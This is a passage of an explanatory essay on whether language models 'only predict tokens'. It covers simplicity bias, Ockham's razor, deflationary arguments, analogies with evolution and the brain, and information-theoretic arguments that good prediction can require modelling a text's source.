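The later work also limits what we should conclude from the Clock and the Pizza. An objective does not logically determine a mechanism, but the whole training setup may lead to similar mechanisms quite reliably. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across many studies, even though an established theory of trained classifiers predicts a pattern with p − 1 dimensions instead of two. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circular patterns emerge from random starting weights by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in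 which parts of a network succeed because their initial weights happen to suit the task. If such theories hold up, researchers may one day use the data, architecture and optimizer together to predict a mechanism before training, which for this task would be a trigonometric one.

### Simplicity bias

Defenders of premise 3 have a better argument than the redescription fallacy. They can accept that many mechanisms fit the same data but argue that training is more likely to produce some than others. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. If the simple functions of text are word statistics, then we should expect language models to learn shallow statistics.

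In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers initially rely on the averages of pixel values and on how pairs of pixels vary together, and use more complicated patterns only later in training.

Belrose and colleagues confirmed this by altering pictures of one class, such as airplanes, so that these simple statistics matched those of another, such as birds. The edited pictures can still look like the originals to a person. But partway through training, one kind of network assigned over 40% of them to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes. The effect faded as training continued.

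They also proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of these simple statistics in text, so they could run a similar test on language models. They generated text from a bigram model and from a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is. They then measured how well Pythia, a family of language models with public training snapshots, predicted this text at different stages of training. A network that relied only on bigram counts would predict the bigram text as well as possible, even though the text makes no sense as a whole.

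The models became good at predicting the artificial text very early in training, between steps 64 and 256. They got better at unigram text before bigram text. Then they got worse at both until about step 1,000, as they learned to predict features of real writing that the artificial text lacked. Later, the larger models improved again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to a new ability to pick up the artificial text's statistics from the passage itself, with predictions improving from the beginning of the passage to the end.

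*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended the evidence to over 1,400 snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer designs. The models' predictions first matched the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. The researchers also tried to reproduce each model's probabilities from three simple quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. At their peak, early in training, these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but never below 50%.

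That is substantial support for taking word statistics seriously, but it doesn't show that half of what a mature model does is counting. A system with a detailed model of the world would also predict the word sequences that are common in real text, since people often write about the same things in the same words. Agreement between two sets of predictions is therefore weak evidence that the same computation produced them. Studies of the models' internals provide more direct evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites work that located a part of the network responsible for bigram predictions and found that it forms early. Michaelov and colleagues add that such circuits persist through training, though they seem to become less effective and less distinct. So models probably keep using the early statistics alongside whatever they learn later.

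### Why the simplest fit need not be shallow

Simplicity bias concerns the order in which networks learn. It supports premise 3 only if learning stops at the early stage, and the same experiments show models moving beyond it. Michaelov and colleagues note that the largest models departed furthest from the simple quantities in the same period that they began to outperform smaller models on standard tests.

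"Simple" also has two meanings in this argument. A function can be simple because gradient training reaches it quickly or because it has a short description. The two meanings differ in the network that learned to add modulo 113. It memorized first, so memorizing was simple in the first sense. But a complete table of answers would take about 87,000 bits (12,769 answers at 6.8 bits each), while the trigonometric rule fits in a few lines. Measured by description length, the network moved from a complex solution to a simpler and less shallow one.

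Description length also gives a way to work out when a deeper mechanism is the simpler account of a text. Add together the length of the predictor and the bits that it still fails to predict:

total length = length of the predictor + T × loss

Here T is the number of tokens. A deeper predictor takes more bits to describe but saves some on every token, so the savings exceed the extra description length once T is large enough. In the earlier example, handling long-distance agreement saved about 0.0026 bits per token on average. Over a trillion tokens, that comes to 2.6 billion bits, or 325 megabytes, which is far more than it takes to describe how English verbs agree with their subjects.

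The simplest rule that fits a small or repetitive dataset can be a shallow one, as when BERT could use the word "not" to find the answers in a test of arguments. As the data become larger and more varied, the shallow rule needs more and more exceptions, and at some point the simplest rule that fits is the one that generated the data.

Experiments with artificial data suggest that transformers can follow this path. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describes work on sequences generated from a known grammar, a set of rules that branches like a sentence diagram. With more training data, the networks captured relations between more distant symbols and so recovered progressively higher levels of the grammar. Millière and Buckner report a similar development in a transformer that had to work out the values of variables in short programs. It began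 with shallow rules tied to particular content and ended with a general procedure for following a chain of assignments, whatever the names and values.

The argument from description length has limits when applied to language models. Gradient training may settle on a patchwork that is longer than the shortest account of the data but easier to reach, because it does not search for the shortest account directly. Human writing also lacks a compact generating rule of the kind that modular addition has. It comes from people with different knowledge and purposes, and no network could contain a complete account of them. The simplest predictor that a real model can reach may combine ordinary word statistics with partial versions of deeper regularities.

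It is also uncertain whether the bias is towards simplicity. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn whichever patterns occur most often, and that the most frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. In that case, networks would learn word frequencies early because those patterns appear often, and they would probably also learn a complicated regularity if it recurred throughout the training text.

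## Whether "it only predicts tokens" is the simpler explanation

The account of how a language model was trained is short, but that is no evidence that the mechanism inside it is simple. Developers adjusted a network until it predicted text well, and the resulting mechanism may be small and crude or large and intricate. Someone who accepts that an objective does not fix a mechanism may still prefer "it only predicts tokens" because it seems simpler than also believing that the model represents grammar, a city or a reader's beliefs. That preference treats the simplicity of the training account as if it were simplicity in the mechanism.

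### A short theory and a complicated eye

The clearest example is natural selection. It is the main process behind the complexity of living things, yet *The Components of Natural Selection*, a W. W. Norton textbook page, calls it "conceptually very simple". Individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

The arithmetic is short too. *Natural Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard equation for a gene that comes in two versions, A and a, which make up shares p and q of all copies in the population. Organisms with two copies of A have fitness w_D, those with one copy of each version have w_H, and those with two copies of a have w_R. The share of A in the next generation is

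p′ = (w_D p² + w_H pq) / (w_D p² + 2w_H pq + w_R q²)

With fitness values of 1.02, 1.01 and 1, a version that starts at 1% rises only to about 1.01% in one generation but passes 99% after a little over 900 generations. The calculation is the same whether A lengthens a wolf's legs or sharpens its sight, because anatomy affects it only through the three fitness values. Similarly, a network's mechanism affects the prediction loss only through the network's probabilities.

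Darwin argued that many rounds of selection could turn a light-sensitive patch into an organ as complex as the eye. *Integrated multi-omics single cell atlas of the human retina*, which draws on about 2.4 million cells from 55 donors, distinguishes more than 110 types of cell in the retina alone. Darwin's theory shows how the eye could arise without a designer, but learning how it turns light into nerve signals requires studying the eye itself.

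Philosophers draw a related distinction between two virtues of a theory. According to *Simplicity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory is elegant if its basic principles are few and concise, and parsimonious if it postulates few kinds of things. Improving a theory in one of these ways often makes it worse in the other. For example, astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it. This added a planet to the solar system, but it let them explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion.

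Postulating a state inside a language model can likewise make an explanation simpler. Suppose that a model picks the right verb form after "The keys to the cabinet", "The keys to the old cabinet" and thousands of similar openings. A state that tracks whether the subject is plural adds one assumption but explains all these cases. Without it, we need a separate regularity for each string of words that can come between subject and verb.

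### Silence and denial

The preference for simpler theories, known as Ockham's razor, has a weak and a strong form. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, calls them the "razor of silence" and the "razor of denial". If A is enough to explain an event, we can leave B out of the explanation (the razor of silence), but we need a further argument to conclude that B is false (the razor of denial). So even if training fully accounted for some output, that would only be a reason not to mention internal models when explaining it. We would need a further argument to conclude that the language model does only shallow statistics, since that means denying that it has internal models.

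Researchers who study animal minds have argued about this for over a century. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed never attributing an animal's behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that most people now read this rule, Morgan's canon, as a preference for simpler explanations. Morgan did not defend it on the grounds of simplicity. In a passage that *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* reprints, he concedes that crediting an animal with reason may often seem simpler than tracing its behaviour to practical experience, but replies that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of truth.

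A dispute about chimpanzees shows how both sides can claim to have the simpler explanation. In one set of experiments, people took food away whenever they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees began reaching in ways the people could not see. Skeptics say the animals were responding to the experimenters' behaviour, without any beliefs about what the experimenters saw. Their opponents answer that this account needs a different makeshift explanation for each experiment, while the ability to read minds would explain them all. Sober concludes that an explanation can be simpler by one notion of parsimony but not by another.

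Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, lists nine definitions of a simpler mental process, some of which contradict each other. Associative learning, for instance, counts as simpler if that means widespread among animals, but not if it means requiring little learning, because it takes a lot of experience. Voudouris describes two computer models of how jays and their relatives hide food. One replays stored memories of earlier visits to a hiding place, and the other adjusts its preferences after each success or failure. Both accounted for the results of 28 experiments. The model without memories of particular visits is simpler by most of the definitions, but Voudouris argues that nobody has shown that hypotheses that are simpler by any of these definitions are more likely to be true. On this view, researchers can use simplicity to think up rival hypotheses but should not use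 it to choose between them.

The hypothesis that a model relies on word statistics is useful because it helps researchers decide which cues and phrases to exclude from a test. There may also be reasons to make it the default, such as how much of the prediction loss a model can eliminate by learning frequencies. But those reasons come from facts about text and training, not from a general preference for simplicity.

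### The "just an X" sceptic

People who say that a language model "only predicts tokens" often give no argument for the "only". In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call them "just an X" sceptics. One of their examples is Gary Marcus's description of language models as "little more than autocomplete on steroids". These sceptics show that a model is an X and then conclude that it is just an X. But Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

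These examples show that the step is invalid, but they are persuasive partly because everybody already knows about the money's value and the rest of Jordan's life. People disagree about whether there is anything more to language models than predicting tokens. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the rhetoric is more persuasive when we are less sure about the other features, as when someone says that a brain is just a network of electrical signals.

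A more careful sceptic can add the premise that statistical text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that establishing this would be a massive undertaking, which nobody knows how to carry out for language models or for brains. They also pose a dilemma. If "everything the model does" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has granted what scepticism denies. If it excludes them, the sceptic begs the question by assuming that the model lacks these abilities.

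The dilemma overlooks that a sceptic can describe the evidence neutrally, as a record of which texts the model produced after which prompts, and claim that word statistics account for the whole record. This assumes nothing about whether the model understands. But the claim is substantive, so the sceptic still has to show that it is true and that word statistics leave no role for anything else.

### Superfluous or excluded

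Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, analyse what such a sceptic would have to show. They examine arguments that use a model's causal history, or the process behind its outputs, to undercut explanations in terms of beliefs, reasoning or other mental states. Some of these arguments are meant to show that the mental explanation is superfluous, because another explanation already covers the behaviour. Others are meant to exclude it, because the system lacks something that the mental state requires. Either kind can start from how developers trained the model or from how it works now, and the paper gives an example of each combination:

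| Starting point | Mental explanation superfluous | Mental explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of experience, since it learned to predict text full of such reports. | Coherent text is no evidence of understanding, since understanding comes only from communicating with other speakers. |
| Present operation | A model's apparent assertions don't require beliefs, since successful token prediction explains them. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game cannot feel pain, since it multiplies matrices and has no body. |

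"It only predicts tokens" is usually an argument that a richer explanation is superfluous. The argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the token-prediction explanation is the better one.

### Do the explanations compete?

A physiologist can explain why someone reached for a glass by tracing signals through nerves and muscles, while a friend can say the person was thirsty. Few people think the first explanation refutes the second. Similarly, the fact that a model predicts tokens may not rule out that it also reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that anyone who sees a conflict must either apply the same reasoning to human minds or explain why models are different.

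They make a similar point about training. Next-token prediction is a general description that covers many tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a task in logic, and completing "2 + 2 =" can be a task in arithmetic. Training on such examples therefore does not rule out learning to reason, but it does not guarantee it either, because both examples are so common in print that a table of word sequences could complete them.

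"It predicts tokens" doesn't compete with a claim about mechanism such as "it keeps track of whether the subject is plural", because keeping track could be how the model predicts. "It predicts tokens by looking up which word most often followed the last four" does compete, because it describes a different mechanism. Most people who say "it only predicts tokens" have something like this in mind, but it needs its own evidence, which the training objective doesn't provide.

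Linguists have made the same mistake. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentators on their work, use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for the idea that language models cannot be linguistically competent because, like older Markov models such as n-gram models, they are statistical models that learn from strings of text. Both kinds of model fit that description, but it doesn't follow that language models share the older models' limits.

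### Is the deflationary explanation better?

When two explanations do compete, the usual argument for the deflationary one is that it assumes less. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is a reason to prefer it only if all else is equal, and that here the deflationary explanation is much less informative.

Their example is the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. Whether a model answers "basket" or "box", one can say that it predicted a token. That description fits every possible output, so we can't use it to forecast which answer the model will give. If we suppose instead that the model can represent other people's beliefs, we would expect it to pass other tests of that ability too.

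If a model solves the task by superficial pattern matching, we should expect it to fail when researchers slightly change the story. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this forecast does not follow from the deflationary explanation, because a model trained on next-token prediction might match patterns or might have a general ability to represent beliefs. They compare that explanation with the claim that all human behaviour is matter in motion, which is true but does not help anyone predict what a person will do.

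By Bayes' rule, the fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't change the odds that its mechanism is shallow, because that fact has probability 1 whether the mechanism is shallow or not.

The complaint applies to the bare slogan, but a fuller description of training that includes the text the developers used does support some forecasts, such as which subjects a model will know most about. Being informative also doesn't make a hypothesis true. If small changes to the Sally-Anne story make a model fail, that counts against the claim that it represents beliefs, and pattern matching becomes the better explanation. Both are hypotheses about what happens inside the model, and experiments can distinguish between them.

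### Reports of conscious experience

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that an explanation based on training sometimes competes with one based on mental states. People write a lot about their pains, moods and sensations, and a model that learned to predict such writing would produce similar reports whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues think this plausibly fully explains how models can report conscious experiences.

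The concession doesn't extend to every ability. A system that reliably gives correct answers to sums it has never seen must have some process for getting them right, whereas a system can produce the words "I am in pain" without feeling pain. Training on human text therefore weakens such reports as evidence of experience much more than it weakens correct answers as evidence of a working method for addition. If the reports are not evidence, whether the system has experiences remains an open question that has to be investigated in other ways.

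Exclusion arguments are more ambitious. The main example in *Deflating Deflationism* is Bender and colleagues' claim that a language model's text cannot be based on a representation of the reader's mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or later, when human ratings guide its training. They also doubt that cognitive science is advanced enough to establish what understanding or consciousness requires. For example, researchers still dispute whether experience requires a body.

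These replies put the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a mental state, but they don't show that any model has one. The paper itself proposes only that people could ascribe beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, in which a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role. Consciousness would require much more. Researchers can look for such states inside a network, so on this account the case for belief depends partly on what they find.

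### Evolution as a counterexample

Natural selection shows that a short theory can describe the origin of a complicated organ. Several writers use it to argue that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. The philosopher Chalmers (2023) imagines a critic who says that all organisms ever do is maximize fitness, and he points out that the best ways of doing so turned out to include seeing and flying. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, offer a deliberately silly version in which humans are "just next-child producers".

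The argument about evolution works as a counterexample. It has the same form as the argument about language models, and its premise about the objective is about as plausible, but its conclusion is false. Evolution also produced bacteria, however, which have neither eyes nor brains. A simple criterion of success can lead to intricate mechanisms or comparatively plain ones, so the comparison gives no reason to expect either in a language model. Chalmers accordingly treats whether current systems have world models as an empirical question, and Hussain and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether language models have cognition.

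Evolution and training also differ greatly. Selection requires a population of individuals that vary and reproduce at different rates, while pretraining ordinarily adjusts a single network by calculating a slope for every weight. Animals act on their surroundings and compete with one another, whereas a network in pretraining is trained on a fixed text that its predictions cannot change. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured cognition in ways that next-token prediction does not. They add that people with goals of their own wrote most of the text, so a network might predict it better by modelling those goals. This last argument depends on what predicting the text requires, and the comparison with evolution does not support it.

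In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a more careful version with two nested processes. Evolution, the outer process, designed the brain's ways of learning, and that learning, the inner process, then shaped each person's brain. Similarly, AI companies designed the training procedure, which then shaped the network. Alexander admits that the popular comparison between reproduction and token prediction is "slightly off", because reproduction belongs to the outer process and token prediction to the inner one.

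The comparison still illustrates why a network trained to predict tokens need not contain anything that resembles the question "which token comes next?" Evolution shaped the human brain, but a person using it to solve an equation is not thinking about having children, and a monk can even use it to choose celibacy. Alexander also suggests that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world model, the same as a person's. The distinction between levels does not support that suggestion, which needs evidence from inside networks.

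### The gene's-eye view

In their 2024 paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues draw a different comparison with biology. On the "gene's-eye view", which Richard Dawkins popularized, natural selection selects only genes. They present this as a reduction that went too far. Some "selfish" genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves even while they disrupt the genome around them, and one can't describe that conflict without considering the whole genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, such as genes, which pass on their structure in copies, from interactors, such as organisms, which interact with the world in ways that determine which replicators get copied.

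By analogy, focusing on single tokens explains how a model assembles a text but not how the sentences and paragraphs are organized. This is a good reason not to explain everything at the lowest level. But sentences and paragraphs are outputs, and more than one mechanism could produce well-organized output. To show that networks have learned this organization, the paper has to cite other evidence, including the networks' use of attention and Anthropic's research on concepts inside a model.

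The paper also claims a deep formal connection between evolution and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries responses and strengthens those that succeed. The strength of each response corresponds to its share of a population, and success corresponds to fitness. The mathematics is sound for simple learners, but pretraining works differently. With the loss measured in natural-logarithm units, its slope with respect to a token's raw score is p − 1 for the token that came next and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.1 and "are" came next, the slope is −0.9, and training pushes that score up strongly. A reinforcement learner would strengthen "are" only after trying it and succeeding. The connection fits some kinds of post-training better than it fits next-token prediction.

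### The brain as a predictor

Predictive coding is a neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals, compares them with what arrives and adjusts itself to reduce the error. If the theory is right, human thought developed largely under a predictive objective. In Alexander's example, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He calls this an oversimplification, and says the brain's learning is closely but "not exact[ly]" like next-token prediction. Hussain and colleagues ask why, if simple predictive objectives are not enough for cognition, the same reasoning would not also apply to people.

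This is a challenge to consistency, so it works only against critics who accept predictive coding, though the example of natural selection would remain for those who reject it. Even critics who accept the theory can point out that the brain receives sights, sounds and pain as well as words, and controls a body whose movements change what it senses next. The linguists Nair and Phillips argue, in a commentary listed in the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), that explaining how people predict language takes more than probabilities estimated by machines.

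Predictive coding is also a theory of how the brain runs, in which prediction errors pass through the brain as signals whenever a person perceives something. A language model normally answers questions without calculating any prediction error. Even if both systems learned by predicting, an account of prediction in the brain would not explain how a transformer arrives at its next token.

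## Why predicting text well can require modelling its source

What people write next depends on what they know, what they want and what they are describing, so a predictor that ignores these things will assign worse probabilities than one that uses them. The formula for prediction loss gives the exact increase in loss. This is a more direct argument about what a language model has to learn to predict text than comparisons with evolution and the brain, which leave that question open.

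### Entropy and divergence

For a given context, let p be the true probability of each possible next token and q the probability the model gives it. The model's expected loss is

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and is the only part that training can lower. In the earlier cabinet example, the model that strongly favoured "are" when "were" was equally likely had an average loss of 1.74 bits, made up of 1 bit of entropy and 0.74 bits of divergence.

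A predictor has a higher loss than necessary whenever it treats two contexts alike although different things follow them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) separates two causes of the extra loss. The network's internal summary of the context may have dropped something relevant, or the network's final step may misuse what the summary retains. Suppose two contexts are equally common, and the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. If the network's summary is the same for both, its best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for "yes", which adds an average of 0.53 bits of loss per token compared with telling the contexts apart. If the final step gives 0.6 instead, that adds another 0.03 bits. A better final step could remove only the 0.03 bits, because the summary no longer contains the information that distinguishes the contexts.

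If the context contains evidence of a fact about the text's source, and that fact affects what comes next, a model that ignores it will have a higher prediction loss. The increase is the average number of bits by which the fact would improve the best prediction available without it.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He argued that to compress the correlations in text really well, a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", even though it seems on the surface to learn only the correlations.

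His example was a detective novel. On the last page, the detective says "the criminal is", and the next word is a name. If there are five equally plausible suspects, a reader who has learned nothing from the clues has a prediction loss of about 2.3 bits on that name, while a reader who has solved the case has almost none.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, Sutskever extended the argument from events to people. He said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a network could deduce them from next-token prediction. He also suggested that a sufficiently good model could extrapolate from ordinary people to how a person of exceptional insight would behave, even if no such person exists.

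The loss formula supports the first half of this argument. If the clues in a novel make one name more likely, using them lowers the loss. But the formula does not specify how a predictor must use them, and simpler methods could also work in the detective example. A model might have learned which characters usually turn out to be guilty in such books, or its training data might have included a review that gave the ending away. Sutskever's claim is about predicting "well enough", and that threshold depends on how much of the possible improvement simpler methods can achieve.

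### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the objective of predicting human writing does not limit a model to the writers' level of ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". The person who compiled the list only had to pick primes and multiply them, which is easy. A predictor reads the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the next two numbers well. If we count each number as one token, a predictor that gave equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes would have a loss of 4.4 bits on "83". One that could factor 8,051 would have a loss of at most 1 bit on "83", because it might not know which factor comes first, and no loss on "97". Multiplying is still easy when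 the primes are hundreds of digits long, but factoring the product is then impractical by any publicly known method on ordinary computers.

A hash function gives a more extreme case. It turns any text into a short, random-looking string, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can work backwards from the string. Suppose a page prints the string first and then the original text, which is 20 random lower-case letters. The writer only had to run the function forwards. The string almost certainly rules out every other candidate, so the entropy of the letters given the string is close to zero. Yet a predictor that cannot invert the function has a loss of about 94 bits on them. Entropy does not depend on how much computation a prediction needs, so the lowest possible loss may be far below anything a real predictor can reach.

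Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, and journalists report events after they happen, but a predictor has only the words that come before the result. People also make mistakes without trying, while predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors accurately, which doesn't make her as error-prone as they are.

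Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that this holds for only some mistakes. A child who forgets to carry when adding will write that 27 + 15 is 32, and a predictor can get this right by applying the same faulty rule. The simplest way to predict a systematic error may often be to reproduce the process that led to it. But Kulveit compares predicting random slips to predicting lottery numbers, and a predictor with limited resources would do better to use them elsewhere.

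### Two writers

In a small example, we can calculate exactly how much worse a predictor does when it ignores the source of a text. Suppose a collection of passages contains only the words "yes" and "no". Writer A wrote half the passages and says "yes" 90% of the time. Writer B wrote the other half and says "yes" 10% of the time. Each passage has one unnamed writer and, given the writer, each word is independent of the ones before it.

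Across the collection, "yes" and "no" are equally common. A predictor that uses only this overall frequency gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit on every prediction. A predictor given the writer's identity would assign a probability of 0.9 to that writer's more likely word and have an average loss of 0.47 bits.

A predictor that starts without knowing the writer can find out from the answers. Before the first one, A and B are equally likely. If the first answer is "yes", Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.9. The probability that the next answer is also "yes" is then

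0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the expected loss on that answer is 0.68 bits. If a second "yes" follows, the probability of A rises to 0.988. If a "no" follows instead, the two writers are equally likely again. The average loss falls with each further answer and approaches the loss of a predictor that knows the writer.

| What the predictor uses | 1st answer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
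| Overall frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The previous word | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All answers so far | 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The writer's identity | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The second row is a bigram model. It gets 0.82 by counting how often "yes" follows "yes", without modelling the writers, and this captures more than half of the possible saving. But it cannot improve further. Over 100 answers, it loses about 21 bits more than a predictor given the writer's identity from the start, while predicting from the overall frequency loses about 53 bits more. The predictor that uses every answer never loses more than 1 extra bit in total, however long the passage, because 1 bit is enough to specify which of two equally likely writers produced it.

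### When a tally is a model of the writer

A predictor doesn't need to calculate anything about writers to get the third row of the table. Let d be the number of "yes" answers so far minus the number of "no" answers. The probability of another "yes" is

(0.9 × 9^d + 0.1) / (9^d + 1)

With d = 1 this gives 0.82, and with d = 0 it gives 0.5. "Yes, yes, no" and "no, yes, yes" lead to the same prediction, so the predictor can discard the order of the answers. Chedid works through a similar case, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, to show that a single running count can replace an entire sequence.

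The summary d is a sufficient statistic for prediction, meaning that it keeps everything in the past text that helps to predict what follows. A sceptic can reasonably say that this predictor contains only a count of words, but that count can be converted exactly into the probability that A is the writer, 9^d/(9^d + 1), and back.

The text also can't be used to tell whether there are any writers. A machine that produced each answer by applying the formula above to its own running tally would generate every possible passage exactly as often as the two writers do. No amount of such text could show which source produced it, and a predictor could not lower its loss by modelling one rather than the other.

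Whether the tally represents the writer therefore depends on what we require of a representation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed. An internal pattern must carry information about the thing in question, the system must use the pattern to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent that thing. If two writers really did produce the passages, the tally meets all three conditions. It carries information about the writer, the predictions depend on it, and it indicates the wrong writer if B happens to begin with two "yes" answers. By this standard it is a model of the writer, though with only one feature.

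The description becomes more natural when the predictor uses the same state for several kinds of prediction. Suppose the passages also contain a word that A spells "colour" 90% of the time and B spells "color" 90% of the time. After one "colour" and no answers, a predictor with separate tallies for answers and spellings still gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. One that pools the evidence gives it 0.82, which reduces its average loss on the next answer by 0.32 bits. The pooled number is still a simple sum, but it is no longer a count of one word. Both answers and spellings change it, because both are evidence about the writer, and it affects predictions of both.

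### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, generalizes the tally to other kinds of sequence. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, not only for the next symbol. A predictor can therefore discard everything about the past except its causal state.

Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the main results in 2001. The causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does. Among all summaries of the past that predict this well, the causal states carry the least information about the past, and any other such summary determines the causal state. The current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. The proofs assume that the symbols are discrete, that the statistics of the process do not change over time, and that the past is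 infinitely long. They take the process's true probabilities as given and do not cover how to learn them from a finite sample.

Despite their name, causal states are the distinctions that matter for prediction, and they need not match the parts of whatever produced the sequence. In the two-writer case, an infinite past would reveal who was writing, so there are only two states. But a predictor that starts at the beginning of a passage needs a separate state for every value of the tally, which can be any whole number. Each writer only tosses a biased coin, so the predictor here has to keep track of more than the writer does.

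The theorems also don't show that a transformer must compress the text into its causal states to achieve low loss. The complete text so far is itself a sufficient statistic, since it omits nothing, and a transformer's attention layers can look back at all of it. For example, the next word after "The key to the old" has much the same probabilities as the next word after "The keys to the old". The two openings are in different causal states because the verb will differ later, but a transformer doesn't need to represent the difference at "old" if it can look back at "key" or "keys" when it predicts the verb. A perfect predictor must give different probabilities wherever the true ones differ, but this doesn't settle whether it uses a compact internal state to do so. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite an experiment in which transformers trained on the output of hidden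 processes did form such states.

### Loss above the minimum

Nobody has trained a language model to the minimum possible loss on human text, and we don't know what that minimum is because we don't know the entropy of human text. The small model in *Nothing from Something* finished with a loss of 4.3 bits per token on web text, and we cannot say how much of that loss came from the entropy of the text. Results about perfect predictors might therefore be irrelevant to real ones.

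The argument also applies to imperfect predictors. Ignoring any piece of relevant information raises the lowest loss a predictor can reach, whatever else it gets right. A loss well above the minimum can therefore still be evidence of what information a predictor uses. In the two-writer passages, a predictor that averages 0.6 bits in the long run must be using more than the previous word, because the previous word alone cannot bring the loss below 0.68 bits.

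Nobody can calculate such thresholds for human writing, so the reply establishes less there than it does in the example. A model's loss might be low because it has learned a lot about writers or because it has memorized many phrases. A model can also lower its loss by improving other predictions, even if it never learns a given fact about its sources.

### The small reward for rare reasoning

If a detective novel has 100,000 tokens, the 2.3 bits for naming the criminal average only 0.000023 bits per token. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes the general point with the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether a model knows the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" has the same weight in the loss. Most of what training rewards is irrelevant to whether the model can reason.

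But following the plot helps a model predict more than the criminal's name. A model that tracks who was in the library and who knows about the will can also better predict the dialogue in earlier chapters, and the same ability helps with news reports, court records and other stories. Across all these texts, tracking people and events should reduce total prediction error a lot, while factoring large numbers would help with only a few unusual lists.

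The network's capacity is also limited, so using it for one ability leaves less for others. Kulveit calls this a problem of "cognitive economy", in which both people and models must divide limited resources among the things they could predict. The objection therefore holds for narrow abilities that seldom help, but it is much weaker for knowledge of writers and the world that affects predictions on every page.

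### The octopus

In a 2020 thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller challenge the idea that text contains enough information to model its source. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns of the conversation well enough to imitate one of the people. Then the other person invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot know what a catapult is or give useful replies about one, because it has only had access to the form of the messages.

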